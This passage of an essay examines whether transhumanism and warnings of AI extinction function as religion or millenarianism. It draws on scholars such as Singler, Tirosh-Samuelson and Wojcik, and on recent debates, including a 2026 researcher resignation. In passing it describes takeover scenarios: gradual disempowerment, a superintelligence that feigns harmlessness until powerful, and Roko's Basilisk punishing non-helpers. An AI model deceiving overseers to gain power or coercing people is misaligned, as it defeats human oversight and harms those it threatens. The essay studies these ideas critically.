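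A third criterion is an ecstatic or transfiguring experience, more direct than older religions provide. Transhumanists promise one, but nobody has yet uploaded a mind, and members mostly read, argue and attend conferences. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) try to fill this gap using the work of the American philosopher William James. In 1902 James defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals, in their solitude, towards whatever they consider divine. He wrote that mystical experiences have four marks: they are hard to put into words, seem to reveal a truth, do not last, and come over a person who is passive. Horváth and Lovász argue that virtual reality, brain implants and psychedelic drugs could produce such states. Like James, they judge an experience by its effects on a person's life and not by its cause, so an artificially induced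 vision could count as religious.

They usefully ask what transhumanists feel, which most of this literature neglects. But a headset that can produce mystical states could do so for a Catholic or a casual user without making transhumanism their religion. They also ask whether video conferencing might be an early transhumanist ritual, since participants leave their bodies behind, but this seems doubtful. James's fourth mark, the mystic's feeling that a greater power has taken over, also fits their case poorly, because transhumanists generally want more control over their minds.

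Amarasingam's fourth criterion combines loose organization with the lack of a systematic orientation towards the wider society. Transhumanists are loosely organized, but they have taken a good deal of interest in the wider society. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a bill to fund nanotechnology. In 2009 he and his partners opened Singularity University at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google, to train executives and policymakers. According to Geraci, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

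Finally, a new religious movement almost always centres on a charismatic leader, and it risks disintegrating when the leader dies or loses credibility. Tirosh-Samuelson says Kurzweil cultivates a personal cult like any other guru. He is transhumanism's best-known figure, but the movement's survival does not depend on him. FM-2030, one of its founders, died in 2000, and Max More's Extropians later closed their institute, but transhumanists carried on in other organizations.

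Transhumanism as a whole therefore meets Amarasingam's criteria only in part, and Kurzweil's circle fits them somewhat better. But even meeting all of them would not show that transhumanism is a religion. The criteria describe how new religious movements differ from older religions, so they are useful for classifying a group that a scholar already considers religious. Many start-up companies, for example, could also claim new knowledge, a loose structure and a founder they could not survive without.

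Amarasingam also gives a shorter list: "charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique, and a fairly complete vision of salvation". Psychoanalysis in Freud's lifetime had the first three. Only the vision of salvation is distinctively religious, and many transhumanists do not have one.

### Tirosh-Samuelson's "secularist faith"

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, takes a middle position. She calls transhumanism a "secularist faith", a hybrid that turns religious themes into secular ones and gives technology a religious meaning. In her view, transhumanists share religious believers' wish to transcend the present human condition, but pursue it by building machines rather than through prayer, ritual and moral discipline.

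Her best contribution is to distinguish a secular enhancement strand from a religious immortality strand. She traces the enhancement strand, which includes gene therapy, embryo selection and drugs for memory or mood, to nineteenth-century humanism and utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. A woman can want to screen her embryos for a fatal disease without having any view about the end of history, but a man who expects to live forever in a computer probably has one.

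However, the technology does not always distinguish the strands. Kurzweil's pills are an enhancement, but he takes them to reach the Singularity. Another person might take the same pills to play tennis at eighty.

Tirosh-Samuelson drops this distinction in her conclusion, where she writes that transhumanism "by all measures" functions as a religion, though a secularized one. Her claim would cover even the strand she considers secular. She also predicts that transhumanism will eventually develop its own rituals, so by at least one measure it did not yet function as a religion when she wrote.

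Sherbert's doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2024), defines religion even more broadly. He follows the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularized concept remains religious. Derrida's example was sovereignty, which once belonged to God, then to kings, and now to the people. Sherbert calls transhumanism a "religion without religion" because it keeps Christian structures, such as faith in a predetermined messianic event, but drops their traditional content. However, he also traces democracy, tolerance and the idea of the secular to Christianity, so the label cannot distinguish transhumanism from the rest of Western politics. He warns more specifically that overconfidence in technology may lead people to accept dangerous sacrifices, which would be worth considering whether or not the overconfidence came from Christianity.

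### Hopkins: religious, but not a religion

Tirosh-Samuelson quotes Hopkins's remark that transhumanism could be seen as "religious, if not a religion", but he meant something narrower than she does. He starts from what he calls the "animal account", which holds that human beings are clever, mortal animals with no grand purpose. Some secular humanists are satisfied with this account. People who find it disappointing may learn to cope with it, hope it is false, or work to rise above it. Religious believers and transhumanists both work to rise above it, so Hopkins thinks they have more in common with each other than with contented humanists.

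He does not conclude that transhumanism is a religion. He uses a moderately broad definition of religion here, as people's relation to whatever they regard as "holy, sacred, spiritual, or divine". Some people might enlarge their minds to understand God better, and for them the technology would be part of religious life, as singing is for a church choir. But singing is not itself a religion, and people can sing the same song in a pub for entertainment.

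This is the most useful of the middle positions because it attributes the religion to people and their purposes. It also explains why transhumanists' vocabulary is such weak evidence of religion. The journalist Brian Alexander concluded that enthusiasm for biotechnology was a religion, largely because its supporters talked about immortality and transcendence. Hopkins replies that people also talk of "preaching the gospel of low-carb eating". In a culture full of religious language, anyone who wants to discuss life after death has few other words to use.

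### Bailey, Singler and Roko's Basilisk

Edward Bailey, an Anglican priest and scholar, looked for religion in places where people didn't use the word. He called it "implicit religion" and offered three short definitions: commitment, "integrating foci" (whatever holds the life of a person or group together), and "intensive concerns with extensive effects". He studied a public house as well as a parish. On his account, a commitment can be religious without belief in God, but it has to shape how people live.

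The anthropologist Beth Singler applied Bailey's idea to a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 Roko, a user of the LessWrong forum, imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would want to have been created as early as possible, and would therefore punish people who knew it might exist but did not help build it. The threat covers only people who have heard of it, so reading the argument would put the reader in danger.

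Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, deleted the post and banned the topic. He wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" (quoted in Singler, 2016, *dont read this post*) and added that he hoped the argument was false. The encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk* reports that the ban lasted five years and that others later dismissed the stories of panicking readers as exaggerated.

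Singler's article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* connects the thought experiment with older religious arguments. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that a prudent person should bet on God, because a believer who is wrong loses little and an unbeliever who is wrong may lose everything. Roko's argument also relies on a very large penalty that people cannot rule out. Singler finds this significant because members of the forum wanted to perfect human rationality and looked down on religion. She told The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopting religious categories.

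Roko's argument resembles Pascal's, but Pascal wanted his readers to believe and worship, while Roko's machine would demand only labour. The resemblance does not satisfy Bailey's definitions, which require a commitment with lasting effects. To show such a commitment, a researcher would need to find people who changed their careers, gave money or rearranged their lives because they feared the Basilisk. A few readers' fright and a subsequent ban by a moderator who hoped the argument was wrong fall well short of that. Epstein nevertheless describes the Basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than an actual church devoted to AI. He names no congregation or practice, and most people who repeat the story today seem to enjoy it as a horror story.

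Singler also argues that members of these communities expect the Singularity to be a being with aims of its own. This expectation is a more promising candidate for implicit religion, because some of them have spent years trying to make such a being safe. That work easily counts as an intensive concern with extensive effects, but so does a doctor's lifelong work to cure malaria.

### Four hard cases

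The table compares the definitions by applying each one to a church that worships AI, a group of religious transhumanists, an atheist who has arranged to be frozen after death, and a football supporters' club.

| | Belief in a god | Chidester | Amarasingam | Bailey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | Only in a god still to be built | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | Yes, as Mormons | Yes | Partly | Yes, for committed members |
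| Atheist signed up for cryonics | No | Depends on the reasons | No, since one person is not a movement | Depends on how far it shapes the person's life |
| Football supporters' club | No | Only if players count as superhuman | No | Yes, for devoted fans |

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in 2015. He registered it with the US tax authorities as a church for the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". As Epstein recounts, Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that people would have no name other than god for something a billion times cleverer than the cleverest human, though he did not mean a god who makes lightning. He closed the church in 2021 and gave away its funds, which had stayed at about $170,000 since 2017. In 2023 he announced that he was reopening it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining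 him.

This church is formally the most religious organization that transhumanists have produced, with a declared god and an official status, but it is a weak case in practice. Its funds stayed the same for years, which suggests that few people were giving, and it opened and closed when its founder chose. It fits the part of Amarasingam's definition about dependence on a leader better than any other transhumanist group does.

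The Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association. Tirosh-Samuelson explains that Mormons believe human beings can progress eternally and become like God, and that they take the knowledge they gain on Earth into the next life. Lincoln Cannon, a leading member, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the coming Singularity were "the same thing" in his mind. The group passes every reasonable test of religion, but it does so because its members are Mormons. Its example shows that transhumanism can be part of a religion, as Hopkins said, but doesn't settle whether transhumanism is a religion without Mormonism.

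The atheist with a cryonics contract is harder to classify. Jordan calls cryonics a distinctive practice of transhumanists but "not a ritual". *The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge 2005) includes two short stories about cryonics that William Sims Bainbridge wrote for a survey. In one, Michael, a medical researcher with an incurable disease, decides to be frozen so that future doctors can cure him. In the other, Mary, a healthy teacher, wants to see what the future will be like. Michael is gambling on a medical cure, Mary seems to be curious, and neither needs to think about the sacred. For someone who organizes friendships, savings and hopes around waking up in a better world, however, the contract could be an implicit religion.

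A definition of religion that is too loose will include football clubs. Hopkins complained that if strong feeling is enough to make something a religion, there is no intelligent way to distinguish a Christian from a fan of the Red Sox, the Boston baseball team. Devoted football supporters meet every week, wear special colours, sing together and sometimes ask for their ashes to be scattered at the ground, which is more ritual than most transhumanists have. A scholar can consistently reply that football is an implicit religion, and Chidester has written about the religious side of baseball. But in that sense of the word, calling transhumanism a religion is no more damaging than calling it a serious hobby.

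### What transhumanists say about it

Jordan welcomes the religious label. He thinks transhumanism has opened a "religious space" in which people could design several religions, and he lists some small ones that already existed, such as the Church of Virus and the Society for Venturism. The designed religions would admit that people had invented them and would revise their beliefs as science advanced. He expects them to help people through the upheavals that new technology will bring. He also denies that transhumanists took their hopes from older religions, and attributes the similarities to longings that all people share.

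Jordan includes Singularitarianism in his list of small religions. For him, a group qualifies if its members call it a religion or if an outsider can readily analyse it as one. The outsider's test covers nearly anything, even a football club, and many singularitarians reject the label. Jordan's own account of transhumanist faith also does not fit Kurzweil's view that progress is inevitable. Jordan describes an active hope that depends on human effort, and says effort would be pointless if historical destiny guaranteed a better future.

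Bainbridge, a sociologist who managed research programmes at the US National Science Foundation, sees transhumanism as a competitor to religion. In his theory, people who cannot get a reward they seek, such as eternal life, accept promises of it from supernatural beings, and priests make their living as go-betweens. If technology could deliver the reward, priests might lose their livelihood, so Bainbridge predicts that churches will try to suppress transhumanism.

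He tested part of this with a pilot survey of 435 people he recruited at a transhumanist conference, religious colleges and a secular university. Each read seven stories like those about Michael and Mary and judged whether the character's plan was good. The character's sex and expertise made almost no difference to the answers, but the respondent's religious belief made a larger one. Among people with no doubt that God exists, 13 percent approved of cryonics, compared with 28 percent of everyone else. The figures were 10 and 28 percent for scanning one's mind into a computer, and 5 and 19 percent for cloning oneself.

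Bainbridge deliberately recruited people with strong views, including transhumanists, so these figures cannot be applied to the general public. They show that devout respondents were less favourable, but not why, which is what his theory tries to explain. Some written comments support his theory. One respondent objected that immortality "is only done by accepting Jesus", which seems to treat Christianity as a rival source of immortality. Others said that a computer cannot hold a soul, or that people should not play God, and they could have held those views without feeling any competition. Most of the less religious respondents also disapproved of cryonics, so religion cannot be the main obstacle to it.

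Something can compete with religion without being a religion, as a hospital does when it competes with a faith healer for patients.

In a statement that Hopkins quotes, the World Transhumanist Association called transhumanism "a philosophical and cultural movement, not a religion", arguing that it defends people's right to control their own evolution and does not explain the ultimate purpose of existence. This is a fair description of the association's programme, though Kurzweil does say what the purpose of the universe is. In its FAQ, the association conceded that transhumanism might serve "a few of the same functions" as religion by offering a sense of direction and purpose.

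In *Is Transhumanism A Religion?* (2018), John Messerly admits that transhumanists and believers both want infinite being and infinite bliss. He still sees little similarity, because he thinks religious beliefs are often superstitious, while transhumanists want to change reality with science. He is really arguing that transhumanism is better than religion. If uploading proved impossible, transhumanists would have been wrong about an engineering project, but that mistake would not make transhumanism a religion.

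### Technology as a whole, and talk of AI as a god

Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, extends the comparison to the entire technology industry. In an article adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*, he argues that the industry's culture repeats the patterns of traditional religion, with prophets, moral codes and threats of damnation. He thinks humans evolved these patterns to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future. He believes many wealthy people in the industry prefer a very big story in which they don't die to accepting that they will.

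Epstein's argument is functional, and it may well be true of some of the people he describes. But his main examples are Levandowski's church, the Basilisk and Cannon's Mormon transhumanism, and most people who work in technology are involved in none of them. His own job also complicates his argument, because he was ordained as secular humanist clergy and ministers to atheists much as a priest would to believers. If people without a religion can still meet the needs that religion usually meets, then showing that technology meets those needs does not prove that it is a religion.

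In the 2020s, some people also began to talk about existing chatbots as gods or oracles. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues call this "GPTheology", after ChatGPT. They collected posts from six Reddit communities, including ones devoted to the Singularity, transhumanism and Christianity. They searched for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant communities, with up to ten comments on each. After cleaning the data, they had 2,051 texts.

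They then used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract the "religious or spiritual points" from the texts as 7,857 short statements. A clustering program repeatedly paired the statements closest in meaning, and the language model wrote a summary to replace each pair. This produced 29 trees, each with a broad narrative at its root and individual statements as its leaves. The researchers sorted the results into apocalyptic prophecies, messianic hopes, everyday rituals and clashes with traditional religion. Some users described simulated conversations with dead relatives as a blessing. Others worried that joining human brains to AI could produce the Antichrist.

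The study usefully collects religious things people say about AI, but its method cannot show how common they are. The researchers searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. Yet they treat users' explicit religious language as confirmation that the idea of GPTheology arose from the discussions themselves. They also asked a language model for the religious points in every text, which may have made some posts sound more devout than they were. Several examples are jokes, such as a user saying he is polite to chatbots so that they will spare him after the revolution.

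Other search phrases, including "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", were not religious. The researchers compare a prompt to a prayer and an AI's unexplained answers to the mysteries of faith. Someone who asks a chatbot every morning what to cook, or whether to leave a husband, may trust it too much, but people have long asked newspaper columnists such questions. Counting how many posts in a random sample about AI sincerely treat it as divine would give a better idea of how many people worship it.

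## Are warnings of extinction by AI also millenarian?

People who fear that AI will kill everyone seldom worship it and do not look forward to its arrival, so they do not fit easily into scholarship about hope. Moravec and Kurzweil, whose books Geraci compared with the ancient apocalypses, offered readers a way to escape death. By 2019, Geraci and Robinson had noted that many people were interpreting developments in AI with "the potential for human extinction" in mind.

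A forecast of extinction is apocalyptic in the popular sense. It is less clearly millenarian, because it doesn't have to include anything good afterward. Crockford counts it as millenarian only because she uses the term loosely.

### A promise and a warning compared

The table compares the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil with warnings like the one Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

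| | Promised salvation | Warned-of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Technology will bring it about | People can still prevent it |
| Fate of believers | Those who live long enough may escape death | They die with everyone else |
| Human role | Build the machines and stay alive until they are ready | Stop building them, or learn to make them safe |
| What follows the break | Minds spread through the universe | No human future, though machines may carry on |

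The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows two of these differences. "If" means that people could decide not to build the machine, and "everyone" includes those who saw the danger coming. Hal Lindsey tells readers that they will escape the Tribulation if they accept Jesus, and Kurzweil tells them that the right supplements may keep them alive until they can upload their minds. But a reader convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares is no safer unless enough other people are convinced too.

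Some accounts of AI catastrophe leave people with little to do. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over work, culture and government until humans have no influence left. He focuses on two 2025 papers, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in both, technology advances under its own momentum, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and society stays passive. He thinks people would fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as hunger strikers and screenwriters have begun to do over AI.

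These scenarios could be poor sociology, as Jedlička argues, without being prophecies. He grants that both papers discuss ways of governing AI, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Forecasts of what will happen if nobody intervenes are also ordinary. Climate scientists, for example, project how far the world will warm without cuts in emissions.

The last row of the table is a simplification, because many people who warn about AI also think it could bring abundance if its makers got it right. Thelot relies on this when applying the six-stage scheme to "doomers", the critics' name for people who give such warnings. In this account, the soiled state is the flawed human body, and the prophecy is that AI will free people from it. The tribulation is mass unemployment, and the threat to survival is a superintelligence that does not share human values. A researcher then intervenes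 by working out how to give it those values, and utopia follows.

But the prophecy and the utopia in this scheme come from the optimists. Earlier in the essay, Thelot says that optimists expect abundance and doomers expect destruction, but then combines the two forecasts into a single story in which the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. The people giving the warnings see catastrophe and abundance as alternatives. In Revelation the New Jerusalem comes after the plagues, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to live in a paradise afterwards.

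A few of the people who warn of extinction by AI come closer to millenarianism than the rest. Hughes (2008) includes in millennialism a redeemer who will "cast down the evil and raise up the righteous". Singularitarians who trusted a small group of programmers to make the first superintelligence friendly had a redeemer of sorts, unlike people who only want the AI companies to stop.

### Singler on hope and despair

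Beth Singler groups people who are hopeful about AI with those who fear it because she thinks both are anxious. Geraci and Robinson summarize her article for the 2019 symposium as arguing that anxiety "stands at the root of both existential hope and existential fear" about AI.

Singler's example of hope was a philosophical society's two-day conference at a British university, attended by about 60 people, mostly young white men. One speaker told them that they had a moral duty to end suffering, and that technology could redesign people to be happier from birth. Speakers described Earth as disposable, since the future lay among the stars. Singler heard anxiety about the present in this optimism. When she suggested to members that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

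Singler's main example of despair was LessWrong's reaction to Roko's Basilisk. She also collected tweets responding to a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, and many of the tweets mentioned the *Terminator* films. She adapted the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that people treat dirt as "matter out of place". Singler proposed that AI disturbs people because it seems to be "mind out of place".

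This explains well why a jumping robot unsettles people, but it explains less about warnings of extinction. Roko's Basilisk is a poor example of such warnings, because anyone who believed in it would have a reason to build it faster, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Anxiety is also too common to distinguish one kind of belief from another, since parents and epidemiologists feel it too.

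Singler is more persuasive when she says that prophecy is a call to act. A prophet who predicts a disaster usually also tells people how to behave to escape it.

### Wojcik's avertive apocalypticism

In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) uses the title phrase for beliefs of this kind, held by people who predict the imminent destruction of the world but think they can prevent or postpone it through "specific spiritual or ritual actions".

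Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in New York, reported messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. According to these messages, a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three-quarters of humanity unless enough people prayed the rosary, did penance and returned to the traditional faith. The Aetherius Society, a religion based on messages from space, says it stores its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases them when disaster threatens. Members credit these prayers with ending the Cold War. In both cases, believers think people can avert disaster, but only by following instructions from a superhuman being.

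Wojcik also describes how believers respond when an expected disaster does not come. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant built fallout shelters in Montana, and their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, named 15 March 1990 as one serious possibility for a nuclear attack. No attack came, and in 1991 she told her followers that their prayers and preparations had prevented the war.

People who warn about AI could one day make the same excuse, crediting their warnings with preventing a catastrophe that was never going to happen. Whether to believe them would depend on the remedy. Outsiders can test whether a safety technique changes how an AI system behaves, but they have no way to check whether a battery stores the power of prayer.

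AI warnings clearly fit Wojcik's broader account of avertive apocalypticism, which includes "less deterministic expressions" in which people rely on their own efforts and may leave spirituality out completely. His examples include Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), on climate change. AI warnings do not fit his opening definition, because testing a model or signing a treaty is not a ritual.

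### Can the category tell AI from nuclear war or climate change?

The category of avertive apocalypticism cannot separate Yudkowsky's warnings about AI from Schell's about nuclear war or Gore's about climate change, because the narrow version leaves out all three and the wide version includes them all. Anyone who plays down AI warnings as avertive apocalypticism must therefore play down warnings about nuclear war and climate change as well, or find some other difference between them. Wojcik says that avertive beliefs may lead people to "confront genuine apocalyptic threats", and he does not use the category to dismiss anybody.

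Warnings about AI also depend more heavily on argument than warnings about nuclear weapons or climate change, because nobody has yet built a machine that could defeat humanity. Nuclear weapons exist, and two of them have destroyed cities. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees, and CDAMM, the dictionary that includes Crockford's entry, reports that recent models are still close to his result. This difference in evidence is a fair reason to treat AI warnings differently, but comparing them with the Book of Revelation would not have revealed it. CDAMM discusses even climate warnings under the heading of environmental millenarianism.

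*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on an online forum, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that hidden religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to that of climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. But climate change is also often described in apocalyptic language. If such language inflated Ord's estimates, it should have inflated both, so it does not easily explain a hundredfold gap.

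Apocalyptic language may still do harm. Flannery (2024), in *Why We Must Stop Saying 'Climate Apocalypse'*, argues that the phrase carries the long history of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism and makes audiences passive when campaigners want them to act. If she is right, people who warn about AI should avoid words like "doomsday" however real the danger is. The effect is evidently not universal, since The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) shows protesters in Washington demanding regulation of AI.

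### Anders's apocalypse without a kingdom

The German philosopher Günther Anders faced these questions during the Cold War in an essay now available in English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019). He wrote that nuclear weapons require people to think about a "naked apocalypse", a downfall with nothing better after it, which he thought almost nobody had done before. Christians expected the kingdom of God to follow the end of the world, and communists expected a classless society to follow the revolution. Believers in progress thought they could have the kingdom without the apocalypse, because things were already improving.

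In these terms, Kurzweil believes in progress and expects a kingdom without an apocalypse, while Yudkowsky and Soares warn of an apocalypse that no kingdom will follow. A critic who treats "AI discourse" as one thing can combine these two halves of the Christian story into something very like Revelation, although hardly anyone on either side believes both.

Anders's critics complained that he was borrowing theological words to lend his subject a false seriousness. He answered that the prophets' talk of the end of the world, though sincere, had turned out to be metaphorical because the world had never actually been in danger. He argued that the word "apocalypse" acquired its literal meaning only in 1945. An unbeliever himself, he acknowledged that this would sound like a provocation.

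He also disputed the comforting thought that humanity had already passed the test by surviving its first years with the bomb. This was a good point, since a serious danger can take a long time to arrive. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent each year, the world would still have a better than even chance of avoiding one for sixty years.

People who warn about AI could borrow Anders's reply to his critics, that the apocalypse he warned of was literal, but it would be weaker coming from them. The nuclear weapons that made catastrophe possible already existed when Anders wrote, whereas superintelligence does not yet exist. The claim that an AI apocalypse is literal therefore depends on first accepting the AI risk argument.

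### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He explained why in seven posts on X. The posts had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

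Several of those people agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building.

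Nothing in Coxon's words quoted here is religious. Other people supplied the religious vocabulary, starting with whoever wrote The Information's headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

Three days after the resignation, the historian Nils Gilman went much further in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026). The title comes from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring about the final stage of history by their own efforts. Gilman thinks Silicon Valley is doing the same, "whether the promised end is superabundance or extinction". In both versions, he writes, a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a process that will soon deliver the last judgment.

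This describes some company leaders better than it describes Coxon. Voegelin was writing about people who wanted to reach the end of history, and Coxon quit his job because he did not want to help. Gilman is mainly criticizing the strange position of those who stayed, who say that their product may kill everyone and keep making it. But he also reports a simpler explanation from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, that each company keeps building because it expects its competitors to do so. Marks compared this to the "security dilemma", in which rival states arm themselves out of fear of each other. This explanation may be a convenient excuse, but countries have entered arms races without being motivated by eschatology.

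Ball uses little religious language in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in the British magazine Prospect. He says people received Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" about AI with "guru-like gravitas". His main complaint is that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He argues that companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men, and that it flatters them to claim their creation could end the world.

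Ball is right that journalists asked too little about where the numbers came from. A chance "above 10 percent" is one man's judgment, though it sounds like a measurement. But Ball's account of who benefits does not fit everyone he names. Coxon publicly attacked both of his former employers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. He told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he published his warning, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

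By December the comparison had reached the entertainment press. In *Is AI Becoming the World's New Religion?*, Drachman (2026) introduces an interview for Vice with Johan Eddebo, a scholar of religion who has worked on AI since about 2020 and also plays in a Catholic black metal band. Her headline is about faith in AI, but her introduction is about fear of it, with doomsday predictions that "inundate us". These are different charges, since a person could have either the faith or the fear alone. Drachman, who describes herself as a Luddite, recommends Eddebo's music as an antidote to the "Spirit of Fear", and her own language is much more religious than Coxon's.

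### Enthusiasts, regulators and the Antichrist

Critics also apply the label "millenarian" to people who want AI to advance faster. Thelot argues that the people saved in the "Techno-Rapture" will be those who can afford the technology. This objection applies to uploading and escape to other planets, but not to warnings that AI will kill everyone, including the rich.

Kevin Kelly, an enthusiast who is a Christian and the founding editor of *Wired*, makes the charge himself. He told Gilman that there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'", because people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that creates new problems. He also doubts that anyone could announce a singularity in advance, since he considers language to have been one and said that no caveman noticed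 it.

The technology investor Peter Thiel made an explicitly religious argument against people who warn of extinction by AI. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition takes power before the end. Recordings soon reached the press. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe. Frightened people would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and that government would halt dangerous technology. Thiel therefore thought a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

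Thiel's argument makes a warning more suspicious the more serious it is, so it would count equally against correct and false warnings. It also shows how freely people can assign the roles in this story. Thelot identifies the Antichrist of the doomers' story as the superintelligence, which pretends to be harmless until it has enough power, while Thiel places him among the people trying to prevent it from existing.

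### Replies

In November 2026, The Korea Daily reported on a debate about the subject between Singler and Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford. Singler said that forecasts of AI destroying the old order and building a new one follow the structure of a religious apocalypse, but that she was questioning how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Croft replied that politicians had failed to take warnings about AI seriously for a decade, and that nobody should dismiss the warnings as myths because of their language. He pointed to AI's effects on warfare, health care and education, which are reasons to pay attention to AI but do not show that it could kill everyone. Singler had not disputed the danger, so the two disagreed less than the debate format suggested.

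In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler suggested to Brickell that people in AI resist the comparison because they find it comforting to address the big questions while ignoring religion's answers, and because they associate religion with prayers, icons and other things they consider irrational. This is probably true of some of them. Others may resist it because warnings of extinction, unlike the Rapture, include no elect and no paradise.

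Amodei has made the comparison himself. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained about AI leaders who talk as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticized "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Gilman nevertheless names Amodei as one of the industry's prophets.

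## Does religion explain why these beliefs come in packages?

People who hope to upload their minds and people who warn that AI will kill everyone expect opposite futures, but they tend to share beliefs that most others find strange. Many expect machines to match human intelligence soon. Many also think that uploading is possible, that science can greatly extend human life, and that the far future could hold so many people that what we do now matters enormously. A *belief package* is a set of beliefs that the same people tend to hold, whether or not one follows from another.

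Religious beliefs come in packages too, but a package may come from shared reasoning as well as from a shared creed. A Catholic who believes in the resurrection of the dead usually also believes in the Last Judgment, because one church teaches both. In the seventeenth century, people who thought that the Earth moves round the Sun generally also thought that the stars are immensely far away, because nearby stars would seem to shift over the year as the Earth moved, and astronomers could not see any shift.

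### How tight is the package?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's career makes these beliefs look closely linked. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later wrote *Superintelligence*. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres writes that Bostrom is a customer of Alcor, which freezes the dead, and that he thinks the future could contain 10^58 people living in computer simulations.

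Leaders are a poor sample, though, because people become famous as transhumanists partly by writing about several of these subjects, so their beliefs will overlap more than those of ordinary members. Hughes, who surveyed the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, reports that most singularitarians expected the Singularity by 2050 but only a minority of transhumanists agreed. Members also differed in their politics. Left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, although the Extropians before them had been strongly libertarian. The beliefs still occur together often enough to need explaining, but members do not share them as uniformly as they would a creed.

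### A story with places to fill

If Geraci is right that Moravec and Kurzweil tell an apocalyptic story, that story could explain why people hold these beliefs together. It has a flawed present, a turning point and an account of what comes afterwards. Somebody who becomes convinced that superhuman machines will arrive by 2045 already has the turning point. If they grew up with such stories, they may then wonder what was wrong before and what comes next, and ageing and uploading are ready answers. They could therefore come to believe in both superhuman AI and immortality without an argument that leads from one to the other.

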